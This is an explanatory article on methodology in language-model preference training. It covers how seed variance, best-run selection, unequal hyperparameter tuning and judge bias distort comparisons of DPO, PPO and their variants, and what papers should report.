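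Comparing scores within each seed can make a test much more sensitive. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used five seeds and, for each one, subtracted the supervised model's score from the score after DPO. Luck in the supervised stage largely cancels out because it affects both scores. The average gain on the paper's main measure was 0.089, with a standard deviation of 0.010.

Different seed numbers don't guarantee different runs, though, and identical scores across seeds are more likely to come from a bug than from stable training. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained models using DPO with three seeds and got exactly 51.18% on the GSM8K maths problems each time. Li's code hadn't passed the seed to the PyTorch tool that shuffles the data, so the tool used its default seed of 0 in every run. After the fix, runs with three different seeds averaged 49.08%,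 with a standard deviation of 0.61.

### What happens when people report the best run?

Choosing the best of several runs inflates the result even when every run uses the same method. The table assumes normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds.

| Runs tried | Average amount by which the best run overstates the method |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
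| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |

The same thing happens when someone tries 20 equally good settings and reports the highest score. Choosing among checkpoints of one run has a smaller effect because neighbouring checkpoints are similar.

A separate test set only partly corrects for picking the best run. If one of ten seeds happened to produce a really good model, that model will also do well on new questions, and a developer who wants a good model should use it. But its score overstates how well the method will work for other people. Estimating that requires training new models with the same settings and new seeds.

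Checkpoint selection can also produce a real improvement, which skews a comparison if only one method gets it. When Claude Code did the training in *ParetoRSI-Gym*, the checkpoint with the best proxy score beat the final checkpoint on separate tests in all five subjects, by 1.4 to 3.2 points. A researcher who used the best checkpoint for a new method and the last one for the baseline could get a lead of about 2 points from that alone.

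*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) is unusually clear that its confidence intervals treat the trained policies as fixed and don't adjust for choosing among configurations. Readers should assume the same about any interval that accounts only for variation across test prompts.

### What do DPO's settings do?

Many of these comparisons use DPO as the baseline, which trains the policy directly on stored pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Its loss is −log σ(βh), where h is the amount training has raised the log probability of the preferred answer minus the amount it has raised that of the rejected one, and σ(βh) is the predicted chance that people choose the preferred answer. This chance reaches 90% when h is 2.2/β, and beyond that point the loss pushes the answers apart only weakly. β therefore controls how far the policy moves before the push weakens.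 The last column below assumes that both answers have 100 tokens and that the probability of each token rises in the preferred answer and falls in the rejected one by the same factor.

| β | h when the prediction reaches 90% | Factor for each token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 220 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 1.02 |

With a low learning rate, training may end long before h gets near 220, so β and the learning rate need to be tuned together.

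In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) ran hyperparameter searches on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst of 16 hyperparameter combinations differed by about 295 Elo points, the unit used for chess ratings, which means the best would win about 84.5% of direct comparisons with the worst. DPO had improved the supervised model by only 176 points, and the worst combinations left the model worse than before DPO.

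Each combination had only one training seed, so some of that gap is luck. If 16 runs differed only by luck, the best and worst would be about 3.5 standard deviations apart on average. Luck seems unlikely to explain all 295 points, because the standard deviation between seeds would have to be about 84 Elo, nearly half of DPO's total gain.

Copying good settings from another project often failed. Mahadik and colleagues ranked the same nine combinations of settings by chat quality at each model size. The rankings agreed between the two smallest models and among the three largest, but every correlation between the small and large models was negative. When they switched to another preference dataset, the combination with the best average across all benchmarks on the original dataset had the worst average on the new one for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models.

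The loss on held-out comparisons was also a poor guide. On average, choosing the combination with the lowest loss gave a result about halfway between the best and the worst. This is partly because β appears in the loss, so losses at different values of β aren't directly comparable. But even with β fixed, the correlation between loss and benchmark scores ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes.

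Sweeping DPO's settings takes less compute than sweeping PPO's, because DPO has fewer settings and doesn't generate answers during training. But that doesn't make DPO less sensitive to its settings. A fair test of sensitivity would vary both algorithms' settings on the same task and apply metrics like those of Adkins and colleagues.

### When one method gets more tuning

Authors often call a comparison fair, but they mean different things by it. *InCo-DPO* (2025) used settings recommended in earlier work for its baseline and searched four learning rates for its own method. The recommended settings also came from a search, but on the earlier work's setup. If the standard deviation between seeds is 2 points, picking the best of four equally good runs by itself raises the reported score by about 2 points on average.

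*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) instead gave both methods the same settings, taken from a successful DPO project. This is a good way to isolate the effect of a changed loss. The methods weren't equally tuned, since the settings were chosen for DPO, but this probably favours the baseline, which makes a win for the new method more believable.

Even when every method is tuned, one may get more tries than another. The search ranges in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) contain 9 combinations for DPO and 45 for N-DPO, the paper's proposed variant, because N-DPO has an extra setting with five values. If all the combinations were equally good, the best of 45 results would still beat the best of 9 by about 0.7 standard deviations on average. The extra setting may well be useful, but only new runs of the chosen combinations could separate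 its benefit from the luck of having more tries.

*Pre-DPO* (2025) comes closer to an equal search for its two baselines. It tried seven values of β for DPO, and 12 combinations of β and a margin for SimPO, a variant that doesn't use a reference model. It then tried four more learning rates with each method's two best settings, for a total of 15 runs for DPO and 20 for SimPO. The paper reports every range it searched. But a two-stage search can miss a β that works well only with a different learning rate.

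### Is DPO better than PPO?

The answer to whether DPO or PPO works better has changed several times, often because somebody improved the training method that had been losing. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) noted that DPO did well on academic benchmarks while products like ChatGPT used PPO. They suspected that the benchmark results came from weak versions of PPO, so they added three improvements to PPO one at a time. The table shows the share of programming problems that a 34-billion-parameter model solved within five attempts.

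| Method | Introductory problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| DPO, with new comparisons of its own answers | 34.2% | 3.7% |
| Basic PPO, batch size 64 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| Adding advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| Adding larger batches | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| Adding a slowly moving reference model | 44.4% | 9.1% |

On the introductory problems, DPO beats basic PPO by 16 points but loses to PPO with the full recipe by 10, so someone who stopped at basic PPO would report that DPO is better. The table gives only one figure per version, but PPO's 26-point gain is far larger than the spread between seeds in any experiment described above.

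The recipe mattered less for dialogue, where even basic PPO scored higher than DPO. On a safety task, however, extra supervised training and four rounds of new comparisons raised DPO's share of safe answers from 55.4% to 99.9%, about the same as PPO's, though DPO's answers were still less helpful. Xu and colleagues say that PPO beat other methods "in all cases", but the 7-billion-parameter PPO model solved slightly fewer introductory problems than the supervised model (29.4% against 30.0%).

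*Unpacking DPO and PPO* also favoured PPO, though only slightly. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, thought that earlier comparisons had searched too few settings. They gave each of 17 algorithms the same budget, with three values for each of three settings, and made over 3,500 runs with a 2-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often some of the trained policies beat the supervised model, according to a 7-billion-parameter judge. REINFORCE is a simple, older policy-training algorithm, and IPO is a variant of DPO.

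| Algorithm | Reddit summaries | Helpful and harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

Here DPO beats PPO by about 10 points on both tasks. With 200 test prompts, the margin of error on a difference between two algorithms is about 9 points, so the gap is probably real for these models. GRPO's 6-point lead over DPO on summaries could easily be due to chance.

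Testing the same number of settings for each method doesn't necessarily give each an equal chance to do well. For PPO, Spangher and colleagues varied the learning rate, the KL penalty and the sampling temperature, but not batch size or advantage normalisation, which had fixed PPO's poor results in the programming experiment. They also collected new comparisons while training DPO, so their DPO results may not hold for the usual version, which uses stored data. On every task, DPO's best learning rate was the lowest one tested, so it might have done better at an even lower one.

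A plain version of PPO did badly in both studies on tasks where other methods did well, which suggests that PPO needs more careful setup. These results don't show that either algorithm is generally better.

### Do newer variants keep their advantage?

Researchers have published dozens of changes to the DPO loss, usually reporting better results than the original. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with ordinary DPO and 19 variants in one codebase, using five seeds for each, and tested the resulting models on GSM8K. None of the variants was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse.

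| Method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 |
| KTO | 50.5% | 2.1 | +0.7 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | – |
| β-DPO | 45.8% | 4.3 | −4.0 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 |

With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance. Li therefore divided the threshold by 19. The results for ORPO and DPOP would have been significant at 5% but were not at the stricter threshold.

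The experiment could easily miss real gains, so "not significantly better" is only weak evidence that a method doesn't help. Li claims an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point, but with DPO's standard deviation, five seeds and the stricter threshold, a gain would have to be around 7 or 8 points to be detected that often. ORPO's 4-point gain could therefore be real. ORPO also trains the model to imitate the preferred answers, and plain imitation of correct solutions reached 54.4% in the same paper, so its advantage may have little to do with learning from comparisons.

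Li reports that 12 of the 20 methods ended training with exactly the same loss on all five seeds, apparently because of the shuffling bug, yet every method's accuracy varied across seeds. If training was identical and the model always chose its most likely token, the accuracy should have been identical too, so it is unclear what some of the standard deviations in accuracy measure.

The variants used default settings, and SimPO's look wrong. SimPO compares the average log probability per token of the two answers, with a target gap of γ/β. Li used a γ of 0.5 and a β of 0.1, so the target gap is 5, which requires tokens in the preferred answer to be, on average, about 150 times as likely as those in the rejected answer. *Pre-DPO* searched β between 2.0 and 2.5, where the same γ requires a factor of about 1.3 at most. SimPO's poor score is therefore weak evidence that a well-tuned SimPO would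 do poorly.

Smaller tests also produced no reliable winner. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) tested IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO on two review-writing tasks, and none consistently beat DPO. In the equal-budget comparison, IPO matched DPO on summaries but scored 18 points lower on the other task.

Some variants are meant to make tuning easier rather than to raise the best score. *ξ-DPO* (2026) has one setting, which it calculates from the data. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two methods, β-DPO and ε-DPO, that adjust β during training. But each adds a setting, β-DPO for filtering the data and ε-DPO for how far β can move. In Li's experiment, β-DPO's results varied almost twice as much between seeds as ordinary DPO's.

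The evidence supports using ordinary DPO as the default and doubting a variant's published lead until someone else has tuned both methods. Some variants may still be useful, because no study here tested many of them with both a proper hyperparameter search and enough seeds.

### How does the evaluation add to the uncertainty?

Even a perfectly repeatable training run can get different scores from different tests, partly because of how many prompts each test uses. The table gives rough 95% margins of error for a win rate near 50%, assuming a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between training seeds.

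| Training seeds | 200 prompts | 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±8.0 points | ±4.5 points |
| 5 | ±7.2 points | ±2.8 points |

With 200 prompts, four extra training runs hardly help, and it is much cheaper to add prompts. With 2,000, the seeds matter more.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine trained models 20 times each on maths problems, changing only the seed used to sample answers. It reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably the range between runs, because independent answers to a 30-question test such as the AIME 2024 competition can't produce a standard deviation much above 9 points. A small gain could still be luck, because one extra correct answer on AIME 2024 adds 3 points, about as much as many papers claim for a new method.

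The method of extracting answers for scoring can affect results as much as the training does. Li found that SimPO went from last place to first at 7 billion parameters, scoring 85.8% on GSM8K against 76.4% for supervised training. These scores count an answer only if it is in the required format. With a more flexible extraction method, SimPO's score falls by 4.9 points to about 80.9% and the supervised model's rises by 3.9 points to about 80.3%, so nearly all of SimPO's lead came from formatting.

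When a language model judges the answers, the choice of judge matters too. Mahadik and colleagues had two judges from different developers rank nine DPO combinations. For trained models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, the rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because its answers were too similar in quality to tell apart. Even when judges agree, they may share a bias.

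A preference for long answers is one such bias. Suppose two policies are equally good, but one writes the longer answer to 80% of prompts, and the judge picks the longer answer 65% of the time. The wordier policy will win 59% of comparisons. A bias like this made reward whitening look harmful in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

A judge's mistakes can also hide real differences. Spangher and colleagues estimate that their judge was right 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, a true difference of 10 points in win rate would appear as 4. Judges probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so the difference should shrink less than this in practice.

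Synthetic labellers make no mistakes, so testing with them doesn't show how well a method handles unclear comparisons. For example, PB² clearly outscored QPA on Walker only when the labeller guessed on close pairs. A ranking of methods based on perfect labels may therefore change when people provide the labels.

### What should a paper report?

For others to judge whether an improvement is real, a paper needs to include:

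- the search range for every setting and every method, including the baseline
- the number of runs each method got, with failed runs
- the rule for choosing settings and checkpoints, and the data used to choose them
- the score of every seed, not only the average
- the code, library versions and exact data splits
- the judge model, its prompt and the length of the answers

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of how to choose comparisons for online DPO, releases its code, judge prompts, data splits and full grid of experiments, and reports the mean and variance over named seeds. Mahadik and colleagues released scores and training costs for every checkpoint, so others can test a new way of choosing settings without training any models.

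Written descriptions of hyperparameter searches are easy to get wrong. Spangher and colleagues list three learning rates in their search, but their table of best settings includes 0.0000005, which isn't one of the three. Their broad results may still hold, but a reader can't tell from the description exactly how many values they tried for each algorithm.

The main objection to all this is cost, which is a serious concern for large models. Mahadik and colleagues used about 8,450 GPU-hours for training, with one seed per combination. At the $3 an hour that Li assumes, that training would cost about $25,000. Sixteen seeds per combination would have cost about $400,000, and their largest model was far smaller than those leading companies train.

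Sweeping hyperparameters on a small model and copying the best settings to the target model is an unreliable way to save compute, because the rankings often reversed with size. Short runs of the target model work better. After about 30% of training, the rankings of DPO combinations correlated with the final ones at 0.63 to 0.90. If a team has nine combinations to try, training all nine for 30% of the usual length and finishing only the best three uses as much compute as 4.8 full runs. The 4.2 runs saved would be enough to train two more seeds of the winner and two of the baseline.

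In simulations by Mahadik and colleagues, search methods that learn from earlier trials beat random search when the budget was large, but a budget of about two full runs was too small to show any difference.

A company that can afford only one run of its largest model can still report that model's score, which others can check if they have access to the model. But one run can't show that a new training method caused the improvement. The company can test the method's effect with repeated runs of a smaller model, as long as it presents the result as evidence about the smaller size. It can also publish its search ranges and failed runs for models of any size at almost no cost, because it already has the logs.
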